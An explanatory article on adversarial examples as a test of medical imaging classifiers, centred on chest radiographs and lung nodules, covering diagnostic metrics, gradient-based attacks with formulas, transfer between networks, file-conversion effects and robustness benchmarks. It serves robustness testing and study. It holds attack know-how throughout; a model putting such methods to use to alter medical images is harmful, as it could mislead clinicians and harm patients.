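# Adversarial examples as a test of medical imaging classifiers, with the case of lung nodules on chest radiographs

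## Chest radiographs, diagnostic classifiers and why test accuracy is not enough

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, by calculation, so that a neural network changes its answer but a person sees the same picture. Computer scientists first studied these images as an oddity of neural networks and as a security problem. In medical imaging, they also serve as a test. A researcher can compute the small change that overturns a diagnosis, then examine it to learn how steady the diagnostic program is or which parts of the scan its answers depend on. Lung nodules on chest radiographs are a good case to study because they are small, doctors often miss them, and companies already sell software that marks them.

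### Nodules and why readers miss them

A chest radiograph (a chest X-ray) records the X-rays that pass through the body to a detector. Denser tissue stops more X-rays, so on the usual display the ribs, heart and blood vessels appear pale and the air-filled lungs appear dark. Because the image is flat, everything a ray passes through contributes to the same pixel, so a rib, a vessel and a small tumour can overlap.

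The *Fleischner Society* glossary of chest-imaging terms (Bankier et al., 2024) defines a nodule as a circumscribed and typically round opacity with an average diameter of 30 mm or less. An opacity is any area that stops more X-rays than its surroundings. A larger lesion is called a mass, and one under 6 mm a micronodule. The definition doesn't specify a cause, so a nodule can be benign or malignant. Spiculation (fine strands radiating from the edge) makes cancer more likely but doesn't prove it. A classifier that detects a nodule has therefore not diagnosed cancer, and studies differ in which of the two they count as the correct answer.

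Readers miss many nodules on chest radiographs. *Oblique views of chest radiography from a designed rotation angle recommendation* puts the false-negative rate on conventional radiographs at roughly 18% to 32%, and attributes the misses to overlapping bone and soft tissue, places where vessels cross ribs, and vessels that run straight towards the detector and so resemble a small round lesion. Detection also depends on contrast and size. In *Could it Be Diagnosed Earlier?*, Tokgöz Akyıl, Abalı and colleagues (2025) cite figures in which readers miss 71% of lesions under 1 cm, 28% of those between 1 and 3 cm, and 12% of those between 3 and 4 cm. They also reviewed the earlier images of 100 patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer at an Istanbul hospital. In 12 patients, the lesion was visible on an earlier chest X-ray that nobody had acted on, and the median delay was 8.8 months. Old scars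 and the area around the hilum, where the large vessels enter the lung, accounted for more of the misses than any other site. This count probably overstates what a reader could have caught at the time, because a lesion is easier to spot once the diagnosis is known.

Software misses much the same kinds of nodules. In *Performance of artificial intelligence-based software for the automatic detection of lung lesions*, a commercial-style detection program missed 67 of 331 nodules. The missed nodules were smaller than the ones it detected, more often partly solid, and more often behind the vessels of the hilum.

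Bradley, Bhartia and colleagues (2021), in *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, followed 2,129 lung cancer patients in Leeds whose general practitioner had ordered a chest X-ray in the year before diagnosis. The first X-ray was negative in 17.7% of them, and those patients waited a median of 204 days for their diagnosis, against 43 days for the rest. Despite this delay, patients with a negative X-ray did not have more advanced disease or worse survival overall. The researchers put little weight on this finding because large, late tumours are both easier to see and more lethal, which makes the group with missed cancers look better by comparison. Among patients diagnosed more than six weeks after the X-ray, late-stage disease was more common in those whose first X-ray was negative (64.3% against 54.8%).

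A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary computed tomography (CT) scan. Doctors usually follow an abnormal radiograph with CT, as *The incidence of lung cancer amongst primary care chest radiograph referrals* describes for British practice. CT is more sensitive than radiography, but it costs more and exposes the patient to more radiation, and a healthy patient gains only reassurance from it.

### From pixels to an answer

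A classifier is a program that assigns an image to a class, such as "nodule" or "no nodule". Most classifiers for radiographs are convolutional neural networks. The input to such a network is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid, each perhaps three pixels by three. At every position a filter multiplies the nine brightness values by nine weights and adds up the products, which gives a large number where the patch matches the filter's pattern (an edge, for instance) and a small one elsewhere. The results form new grids, and the next layer runs its own filters over those. After each layer comes a simple non-linear step, commonly one that sets negative values to zero, and from time to time the network shrinks the grids. Late layers therefore respond to larger and more complicated arrangements than early ones. At the end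 the network combines everything into a single number *z*, and a fixed formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88, and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12.

To train the network, developers run thousands of labelled films through it, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This procedure strengthens any pattern that helps to predict the label, whether or not a radiologist would recognise it. Most of the difficulties in later testing result from this.

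To turn the score into an answer, someone has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the program reports a nodule. With a lower threshold, the program catches more nodules but also raises more false alarms. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a nodule only if somebody has checked the scores against real frequencies and corrected them.

Networks that "find nodules" may be doing rather different jobs:

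- Classifying a whole image: one film goes in, one score comes out. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, worked this way. They took a public collection of 112,120 radiographs with 14 disease labels and reduced the task to "disease" or "no disease". Such a network can use anything on the film, including a hospital's marker in the corner.
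- Classifying a small region: the input is a square cut from the film, and the score applies to that square alone. The marker is usually out of the picture, but so is the rest of the chest, and someone or something has to pick the square.
- Locating a nodule: the output is one or more positions. Here a program can be right that the film contains a nodule and wrong about where.

### Counting hits and false alarms

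Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 films, of which 50 contain a nodule. The counts are invented.

| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Score below threshold | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of films with a nodule that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of films without a nodule that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all films that it classifies correctly, here 895 of 1,000, or 89.5%. A program that labelled every film "no nodule" would have a higher accuracy, 95%.

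If the threshold is lowered, the classifier might flag 45 of the 50 nodules but also 190 of the 950 clear films, raising sensitivity to 90% and lowering specificity to 80%. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (100% minus specificity) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The area under it summarizes the classifier's performance without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen film with a nodule gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without one, which is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for perfect ranking.

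Specificity is a poor measure for programs that locate nodules, because a single film can have several false marks, so researchers count false positives per image instead. In *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection*, a program for CT marked 96 of 100 nodules but also left 300 false marks on 43 scans, or 7.0 per scan, so its 96% sensitivity means little on its own. Results also depend on what counts as a hit. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, had their network mark five points on each radiograph and accepted any point within 2.5 cm of the tumour's centre. A nodule is at most 3 cm across, so a point outside it can still count as a hit.

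These figures also vary with the patients studied and the definitions used. Dwyer-Hemmings and Fairhead (2021), in *The diagnostic performance of chest radiographs for lung malignancy*, pooled studies of patients who saw their general practitioner with symptoms, and found a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 68%. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of imaging techniques for early detection of intrathoracic cancers*, found sensitivities from 33.3% to 75.9%, the lowest in a screening study of people without symptoms who had worked with asbestos. Bradley and colleagues found a sensitivity of 82.3%, but they counted a report of pneumonia as a positive film, and they note that following patients for two years instead of one would probably have lowered the figure.

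Rarity is the main reason that most alarms are false. In the invented table, 40 of 135 alarms are real, about 30%. If only 10 films in 1,000 contained a nodule, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 real alarms and 99 false ones. Grigore and colleagues describe a British team that ran Samsung's nodule software on 5,722 radiographs requested by general practitioners. Only 5.6% of the software's alarms corresponded to lung cancer. The team suspected the training and validation data, which came from hospitals in Korea, Germany and the United States, where cancer is more common than in general practice. They may be right, but the 5.6% figure alone can't establish it. Specificity was 83.2%, or about 17 alarms for every 100 people without cancer, which is enough for false alarms to far outnumber real ones when the disease is this rare. Some of the "false" alarms may also have been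 real nodules that were benign.

Even with perfect data on prevalence, all these measures would also be limited because they are averages over one particular set of images. They measure how often a network was right, but not what its answers depended on. Two networks can have the same area under the curve even if one responds to the nodule and the other to something that tends to accompany nodules in that set. The averages also do not show how close each correct answer was to being wrong.

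### The same calculation as attack and as test

Woods and colleagues credit the discovery of adversarial examples to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in 2013 that they could alter a network's output almost at will with changes too small to see. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a quick way to make them, the fast gradient sign method. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error on a fixed image, while an adversarial calculation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the error. The resulting change to the image is called the perturbation. Random noise of the same size usually does little harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out, but an adversarial perturbation changes thousands of pixels by tiny amounts that all move the score in the same direction.

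Radiograph classifiers proved as vulnerable to adversarial examples as other classifiers. The networks of Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues classified 70% to 73% of 200 test films correctly. After perturbations computed with full access to the networks, accuracy dropped to between 0 and 1%, and the altered films were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Their software kept enlarging each change until the classification flipped, which almost guaranteed a low score, so the small size of the changes needed is more informative than the final accuracy.

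An attacker and a tester can run the same computation for different purposes. An attacker has a motive, such as money or malice, and needs one particular wrong diagnosis to get past the people who handle the image. The attacker also needs access to the image, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues point to its transfer over the internet or a hospital network as an opportunity. If hospitals close that route, the attack fails even if the classifier is fragile.

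A tester already has the images and usually the classifier's weights, and does not need to deceive anyone. She wants to know how large the smallest successful change is, where it falls on the radiograph, and whether it resembles anything medical. A failed attempt is also useful if the search was thorough. Her results describe the classifier, so they hold even if the computer network is secure and nobody ever tampers with a radiograph. They therefore do not estimate how likely an attack is.

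A tester of a diagnostic network usually has one of these questions in mind:

- *How stable is the answer?* One might expect the score to settle this, with 0.95 safer than 0.6. It doesn't, because the score can change steeply in one direction and slowly in another, and a confident answer may sit closer to reversal, measured in pixel changes, than a hesitant one. The tester has to search for the smallest change that flips the answer, film by film.
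- *Is the explanation true to the network?* Many programs come with a heat map, a coloured overlay that is supposed to mark the regions that influenced the answer. A patch of red over a nodule is reassuring to a doctor whether or not the network used the nodule. Woods and colleagues reasoned that if the map is reliable, an adversarial change ought to fall mainly inside the region it marks, and they checked this on lung nodules.
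- *Does the network use medical evidence?* This is separate from the question about explanations. A heat map that highlights a hospital's marker may be an entirely accurate account of a network that has learned to recognise the hospital. The calculation can reveal which patterns move the score, but whether such a pattern is a sign of disease is something radiologists and pathologists have to judge.

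## How an adversarial change to a medical image is computed

Researchers call any method of making an adversarial example an attack, even when people use it to test their own classifiers. Most attacks repeat the same steps: measuring the network's error, calculating how each pixel affects it, changing the pixels to increase it, and reducing the total change to the image if it exceeds a set limit.

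### Loss, gradient, step and projection

The measure of error is the loss, which developers also use in training. For a film that does contain a nodule, a common choice is

loss = −ln(score)

For a film with a nodule, a score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, and a score of 0.17 gives a loss of 1.77. For a film without a nodule, the loss is calculated from 1 − score instead. In both cases, a larger loss means a worse answer.

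The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a grid with one number per pixel. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight affects the loss during training, can compute these numbers for all pixels in a single pass back through the layers.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) turns this grid into a perturbation in one step:

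x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, f(x) the network's output, y the correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest change allowed to each pixel. Every pixel therefore becomes brighter or darker by exactly ε, whichever raises the loss. The formula ignores how strongly each pixel affects the loss because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another.

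FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π_ε( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x_t), y)) )

The symbol Π_ε stands for projection, which moves any pixel that has gone over the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Suppose a pixel starts at a brightness of 120, the budget is 3 grey levels and each step is 1, so the pixel can end anywhere from 117 to 123. Four upward steps in a row take it to 121, 122, 123 and 124, and projection then returns it to 123. If the sign of its gradient flips, the pixel moves back down.

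In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods on a network that separated chest radiographs with a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) from films with no finding. Their PGD began at a random point inside the budget and took 20 steps, each a tenth of the budget. The network classified 94% of unaltered films correctly. With a budget of 0.3/255 per pixel, FGSM reduced this to 16.3% and PGD to 0.6%, so recomputing the gradient made the attack substantially more effective. However, the network was weak even on unaltered films, where the area under its ROC curve was only 0.61, and much of the 94% probably came from films without the disease.

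### Two ways to measure the size of a change

The budget in these formulas limits the maximum change per pixel, which papers call the L∞ norm. The main alternative is the root-mean-square change: square the change at every pixel, average the squares and take the square root. For a perturbation δ over n pixels,

root-mean-square size = √( (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n )

The maximum change and the root-mean-square size can differ greatly. If every pixel in a 256 × 256 image changes by one grey level, both equal 1. If only one pixel changes, by 128 levels, the maximum is 128 but the root-mean-square size is 0.5. Many papers instead report the L2 norm, which is the root-mean-square size multiplied by √n and so grows with the number of pixels, n.

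Budgets from different papers also need converting to the same pixel scale before they can be compared. A budget of 0.02 is about 5 grey levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but half that if they run from −1 to 1. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to the range −1 to 1, so their budget of 1/255 may mean half a grey level.

You can't tell from either measure whether a person would notice the change. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, applied the same budgets to retinal photographs, chest radiographs and microscope images of lymph nodes. The changes were easiest to see on the radiographs, where a change of 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale was already faintly visible. The paper's first authors judged visibility by comparing altered and original images side by side, and they acknowledge that a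 blinded study with medical experts would be better.

### How tiny changes add up: a linear example

A much simplified classifier shows how changes this small can reverse an answer. It has no layers. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the products:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose the image has 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. For one such image, z is 1, so the formula from the previous section gives a probability of 0.73 that a nodule is present.

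Now darken every pixel with a positive weight by 1/255, a single grey level, and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each pixel lowers z by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004, which is nothing by itself. But all 65,536 contributions have the same direction:

65,536 × 0.01 × (1/255) ≈ 2.57

So z falls from 1 to −1.57, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.17.

If the signs are random instead, about half the contributions raise z and half lower it. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels:

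√65,536 × 0.01 × (1/255) ≈ 0.01

The probability stays at 0.73. Both perturbations change every pixel by one grey level, and a person could not tell them apart, but one changes the score 256 times as much as the other.

Bortsova and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real networks. On chest radiographs, FGSM perturbations lowered the area under the curve from 0.75 to 0.55. When they shuffled the same pixel changes to random positions, the area stayed at 0.75, so the drop came from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

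In a real network, the weights on the pixels are not fixed as they are in the linear example. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual explanation, that adversarial examples arise because networks are built from piecewise linear parts. Around any one image, such a network behaves much like the sum above. A larger change moves the image into a region with different effective weights, where the direction that was worst at the start may no longer be the worst. Real pixels also vary in how much they affect the score, and many have almost no effect. The weight of 0.01 was arbitrary too. With weights of 0.001, the score would move by only 0.26 and the answer would not change. The example also doesn't prove that larger images are more fragile, since a network trained on more pixels may give each one less weight.

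It also does not explain why training produces networks with this weakness. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, suggest that real images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids, and that training hardly constrains what a network does outside that part. An adversarial perturbation would then move an image a short distance out of it. They offer this as a hypothesis, which their experiments support only partly.

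### The smallest change, and one change for many images

FGSM and PGD search for the worst change within a given budget. A tester who wants to know how close an answer is to reversal needs the smallest change that flips it. In the linear example, lowering z from 1 to 0, where the two classes tie, takes 1/2.57 of the change described above, or 0.39 of a grey level per pixel.

DeepFool applies this reasoning to real networks. It treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the shortest route to the point where the classes tie, moves there, and repeats until the class changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses a general optimiser. In its best-known form, it minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty that applies while the correct class still leads. Ma and colleagues used a version with a fixed budget, which minimises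 the penalty with the PGD loop and has an extra setting for how far the wrong class must lead. Neither method guarantees that it has found the smallest change, so the size of the change it finds is only an upper limit on the true minimum.

All these methods compute a new perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes the classifier's answer on many images. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, started with a pattern of all zeros. Their algorithm picks a training image at random, computes a small FGSM step for it, adds the step to the pattern, keeps the total within a size limit and repeats the process with another image. A variant pushes every image towards one chosen class. The finished pattern can be applied to a new film without further calculation.

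### Access to the network, and transfer

The gradient formulas require the network's weights, and access to the weights is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access does not have them. Some black-box attacks send many altered images to the network and estimate the gradient from the scores it returns. Others compute the perturbation on a different network, called the surrogate, without ever querying the target. If the resulting adversarial example also misleads the target, it is said to have transferred.

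An adversarial change computed on one network can transfer to another because networks trained for the same task often have similar boundaries between the classes. How often this happens depends on how similar the networks are, and the first medical studies reported very different rates.

### The first medical demonstrations

In April 2018, Finlayson and colleagues reported attacks on three classifiers they had trained on public images: one for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina from diabetes) in photographs of the eye, one for pneumothorax in chest radiographs and one for melanoma in magnified photographs of the skin. All three used the ResNet-50 design and were pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 0.02, but did not state the pixel scale. For the black-box test, they computed the perturbations on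 a second, independently trained network of the same design.

| Images correctly classified | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |

In the white-box test, the average confidence of the wrong answers was 100%. The researchers also pasted adversarial patches, which are small computed images, onto each picture. These patches are visible, so they don't count as slight changes. On chest films, a computed patch reduced accuracy to 0%. A control patch made from the radiograph that the network classified most strongly left accuracy at 92.1%, so covering part of the film was not enough to cause the errors.

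Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues brought the security argument to a wider readership in a follow-up article in *Science*, *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (2019).

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, whose white-box results appeared in the previous section, tested ten attacks on two chest X-ray networks. Five used gradients, among them FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and two used only the networks' output scores. The other three blurred the film, reduced its contrast or added random noise until the network's answer changed. Blurring reduced accuracy to between 3% and 6%, but people could usually see it, so these films are degraded images rather than adversarial examples. When the researchers passed the gradient-based films from one network to the other, accuracy was between 43% and 59%, compared with 70% to 73% on unaltered films. This transfer was far weaker than Finlayson and colleagues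 found. In one case, a network's accuracy rose from 70% to 81% on films whose contrast had been reduced to mislead the other network.

A one-pixel attack, which tries to change the classifier's answer by altering a single pixel, failed on all 200 films. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues attributed this to the images being greyscale, since a grey pixel offers less to change than a coloured one. That explanation looks doubtful, because *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* later reported successful one-pixel attacks on nearly all the kinds of medical image it covered, including X-rays. A failed attack may reflect the search method, or the particular network and image size, more than it reflects radiographs in general.

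Hirano and colleagues tested universal perturbations on seven network designs, also using skin, retinal and chest images. The chest task was to distinguish pneumonia from normal films, and the networks averaged 98.4% accuracy on a balanced set of 540 test films. One pattern changed the Inception V3 network's answer on 81.7% of the films, compared with 2.4% for a random pattern of equal size. The pattern's L2 norm was 4% of the average image's, which works out from the paper's figures to a root-mean-square change of 5 to 6 grey levels. That is much larger than the budgets Ma and colleagues used for individual films, although Hirano and colleagues judged the change almost imperceptible.

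For two of the other networks, VGG16 and VGG19, the pattern pushed nearly every film into one class. This changed only about half the answers because there were equal numbers of pneumonia and normal films, and about half were already classified that way. The figure is therefore not evidence of partial resistance. When the researchers aimed for a chosen class from the start, patterns half that size sent 92% to 98% of chest films into it on all seven networks.

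These patterns hardly transferred between model designs, except on skin images. A pattern computed on Inception V3 changed about 10% of the other designs' answers for chest films and 2% for cross-sectional scans of the retina, but about 45% for skin images. Hirano and colleagues suspect that colour and a larger number of classes help patterns transfer, since the skin task had seven classes and the chest task had two.

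These demonstrations showed that the calculation works on medical classifiers, but they left the conditions for transfer unclear because they differed in design, pre-training and task all at once. White-box tests with FGSM or PGD then became a common set-up, as the table of studies in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) shows.

### Pre-training, training data and transfer

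Bortsova and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time. They used two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and trained each on three tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy, 14 chest diseases plus "no finding", and breast cancer spread in lymph node tissue. Some networks started from ImageNet pre-training and others from random weights. They also split each set of training images in half by patient, so that target and surrogate could be trained on different patients. Every perturbation was limited to 0.02 on the −1 to 1 scale, or about 2.5 grey levels.

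The table gives the area under the curve for the target network, averaged over FGSM, PGD and the two designs. Lower values mean stronger transfer, and at 0 the network ranks every diseased image below every healthy one.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target from random weights | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
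| Both pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both from random weights, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both from random weights, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both from random weights, same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both from random weights, different designs and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

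For eye and chest images, pre-training made transfer much stronger, even between networks of different designs. The shared starting point seems to matter more than pre-training itself. A pre-trained eye network's performance dropped to 0.00 on images computed with another pre-trained network of the same design, but only to 0.80 when the surrogate had started from random weights. Bortsova and colleagues think pre-trained networks retain features from ImageNet and so end up with similar boundaries between classes.

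For lymph node images, by contrast, pre-training weakened transfer and did not improve accuracy on unaltered images. Pre-training had its largest effect on transfer for eye images, where it also improved accuracy most. This is consistent with the idea that networks retain features from pre-training, but three tasks are too few to establish a general rule. When the researchers repeated the test with lymph node networks trained on a tenth of the images, pre-training increased transfer for that task too.

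Training the surrogate on different patients weakened transfer in all three tasks when the surrogate and target had the same design. When their designs differed, changing the patients made little further difference for chest and lymph node images. Both halves of the data came from the same source, so these figures probably overstate transfer from a surrogate trained on another hospital's films.

This partly explains the early disagreement. Finlayson and colleagues used pre-trained networks of the same design, which favours transfer. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained two different designs from scratch. The universal patterns of Hirano and colleagues fit this explanation less well, because they transferred weakly between designs on chest films even though all the networks were pre-trained. A pattern that has to work on every film may depend more on the details of one network, but the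 experiment didn't test that.

Poor transfer is weak evidence that a network is stable. Bortsova and colleagues trained chest networks from random weights on a tenth of the films, and transferred perturbations lowered the area under the curve only from 0.64 to 0.63. But these networks were poor classifiers to begin with, and nobody computed perturbations on them directly. The researchers recommend that developers of deployed systems keep design details private and avoid standard components where they can. This makes attacks harder for an outsider, but the network remains just as sensitive to its own worst-case changes. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer attack that concentrates on the lesion and aims for high transfer.

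### What happens between the detector and the network

In all of these calculations the perturbation is a grid of exact numbers. A hospital radiograph goes through several conversions before it reaches a classifier. *Pediatric radius torus fractures in x-rays* describes a typical sequence for wrist films. The hospital archive stored them in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, with 12 or 16 bits per pixel. The researchers cut off the extremes of the brightness range, enhanced local contrast, converted the result to 8 bits (256 grey levels) and shrank it to the network's input size. Chest X-ray classifiers also usually work with fewer than 12 bits per pixel, according to *WindowNet*.

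The medical demonstrations mostly avoid these steps. Bortsova and colleagues, for example, shrank their radiographs to 256 × 256 pixels before altering them and assumed the altered image goes directly into the network. If someone altered the full-size radiograph, shrinking it would average neighbouring pixels, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel would partly cancel out. How much would survive depends on the pattern and the scaling method.

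Conversion to 8 bits can erase the smallest perturbations, depending on whether they are added before or after it. In the linear example, the minimal change was 0.39 of a grey level. If the original image is already in 8-bit format, saving the altered version in that format rounds every pixel back to its original value. A 12-bit image has 16 brightness steps for each 8-bit level, so its pixels lie at various points between two levels. A perturbation added before the conversion pushes roughly 39% of the pixels across a rounding threshold. Each of those pixels changes by a full level, and the score moves about as far as it would have without rounding. *Adversarial example defense based on image reconstruction* reports that reducing the number of levels in small non-medical images protected well against weak perturbations and less well against stronger ones.

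JPEG compression can partly undo a small adversarial change, but it does little against larger ones. Dziugaite and colleagues saved adversarial photographs as JPEG files at quality 75, a moderate setting. Before any change, the network they tested gave its top class an average probability of about 0.6. An FGSM perturbation of 1/255 cut this to below 0.15, and JPEG brought it back to just over 0.4. With perturbations of 5/255 or 10/255, compression hardly helped. Applying JPEG's pixel changes in scrambled order gave no recovery, so the partial recovery at 1/255 did not come from extra noise blurring the pattern. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reported that JPEG easily removed DeepFool's minimal perturbations from small everyday images, but that very heavy compression caused errors of its own. These results are from a decade ago and concern photographs. Radiographs have smooth gradations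 and different file settings, so they may behave differently.

Ordinary file conversion also alters images in ways that networks can detect. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) converted digital microscope slides to DICOM with two different programs. A pathologist and several scientists saw no difference between the originals and the copies, but the researchers could train networks to distinguish them, more easily at high resolution and for one of the programs. The same image in two hospital systems may therefore not be the same input to a classifier, although slides differ from radiographs. These changes are not adversarial examples, because nobody optimised them to mislead a classifier.

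An attacker's perturbation has to remain intact through all these conversions. A tester can skip them by adding her perturbation directly to the numbers that enter the network. Even if file compression would have erased the change, she can still measure how steeply the score falls in that direction, but she would have to run the whole chain to find out whether the complete system reacts the same way.

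## Using adversarial examples to measure and compare diagnostic networks

A tester can also use these calculations to compare networks, by attacking several in the same way and recording how much accuracy each one keeps. Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, proposed this as a benchmark for medical imaging. They argued that an ordinary test set is a poor measure of how a network handles outliers and noisy images, and that computing adversarial examples is much cheaper than collecting and labelling a varied enough set of real images.

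### Equal accuracy, unequal stability

They tried the idea on two tasks. The first was classifying skin lesions. They trained three networks on half of a library of 1,300 magnified photographs in ten classes and tested them on the other half. The second was segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel of a brain scan to an anatomical structure. They had 27 scans and kept about a fifth for testing, so the brain results come from five or six people. They scored segmentation by Dice overlap, which is twice the area shared by the network's map and the correct map, divided by the sum of the two areas, so a perfect map scores 1.

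On the photographs they used FGSM, DeepFool and a saliency map attack, which alters the pixels with the largest effect on the answer. On the scans they used an attack that pushes the network towards a wrong map chosen by the researchers. One map was blank, one had some pixels assigned to a wrong structure, and one had a single structure enlarged. They computed all the perturbations on separately trained networks, so the results measure how well the perturbations transfer to other networks.

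As a control, they added random noise typical of each type of image. They matched the noisy images to the adversarial images by structural similarity, a score that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if the images are identical. Both sets of altered images scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the originals.

| Network | Unaltered | Random noise | Adversarial (average) |
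|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: Inception V3 | 71.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |
| Skin: Inception V4 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 63.3% |
| Skin: MobileNet | 80.0% | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| Brain: SegNet | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Brain: U-Net | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Brain: DenseNet | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Inception V4 and MobileNet had similar accuracy on unaltered photographs, but adversarial examples reduced it to 63.3% and 56.4%, respectively. U-Net and DenseNet both scored 0.86 on unaltered brain scans, but on adversarial examples U-Net's score fell to 0.45 and DenseNet's to 0.67. Paschali and colleagues concluded that test-set accuracy is not enough to choose between networks. The brain results support this conclusion fairly well, despite the small number of patients.

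The skin result depends heavily on one attack. FGSM left Inception V4 at 43% and MobileNet at 27%, averaged over the networks that supplied the perturbations. With the other two attacks, Inception V4 stayed at 73% to 74% and MobileNet at 71%. This is unsurprising for DeepFool, because a change that barely crosses one network's boundary between classes may not cross another's.

Measuring robustness by the drop in accuracy favours networks that were inaccurate to begin with. A program that gives every image the same answer would have no drop. Paschali and colleagues also count the small drop of Inception V3, about 7 points, as a sign of robustness, but this network began ten points behind Inception V4 and ended level with it. A hospital using Inception V4 would get ten more correct answers per hundred ordinary photographs than with Inception V3, and about as many under attack.

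Testing with random noise alone would have led to the same choice of network as the attacks in each task. The gap between Inception V4 and MobileNet was even larger under noise (11 points) than under attack (7 points). The attacks were more informative for the brain scans, where U-Net and DenseNet differed by 0.21 under attack but only 0.09 under noise.

### A score for the whole curve

Results like these depend on how large a change the attack may make. To avoid choosing one budget, Woods and colleagues plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation and measure the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, one that has learned nothing from the images. They call it the accuracy-robustness area. If accuracy falls in a roughly straight line, the area is close to that of a triangle:

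area ≈ ½ · S · (A − N)

Here A is the accuracy on unaltered images, N is the naive accuracy, and S is the perturbation size at which the classifier's accuracy falls to N. Size is the root-mean-square change, on a scale where 1 is the difference between a black and a white image.

Their worked figures come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs in ten classes, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. One network came from the group of Aleksander Madry, which had used adversarial training (training on adversarial examples with their correct labels). It classified 90.9% of unaltered images correctly and lost all predictive power at a size of about 0.03:

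½ × 0.03 × (0.909 − 0.1) = 0.0121

The network of Woods and colleagues classified only 68.4% correctly but held out to about 0.07:

½ × 0.07 × (0.684 − 0.1) = 0.0204

The areas under the actual curves were 0.0124 and 0.0197, so the approximation works well. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.0013.

By this measure, the second network is clearly better, even though it misclassifies almost a third of unaltered photographs. The two curves cross at a change of about 0.013, or a little over 3 grey levels, and for smaller changes the first network is more accurate. Woods and colleagues note that a change of 0.013 is generally invisible, so a tester who cares only about invisible changes would choose the first network, despite its smaller area. A fair comparison of two networks requires the whole curves, because the areas don't show where the curves cross.

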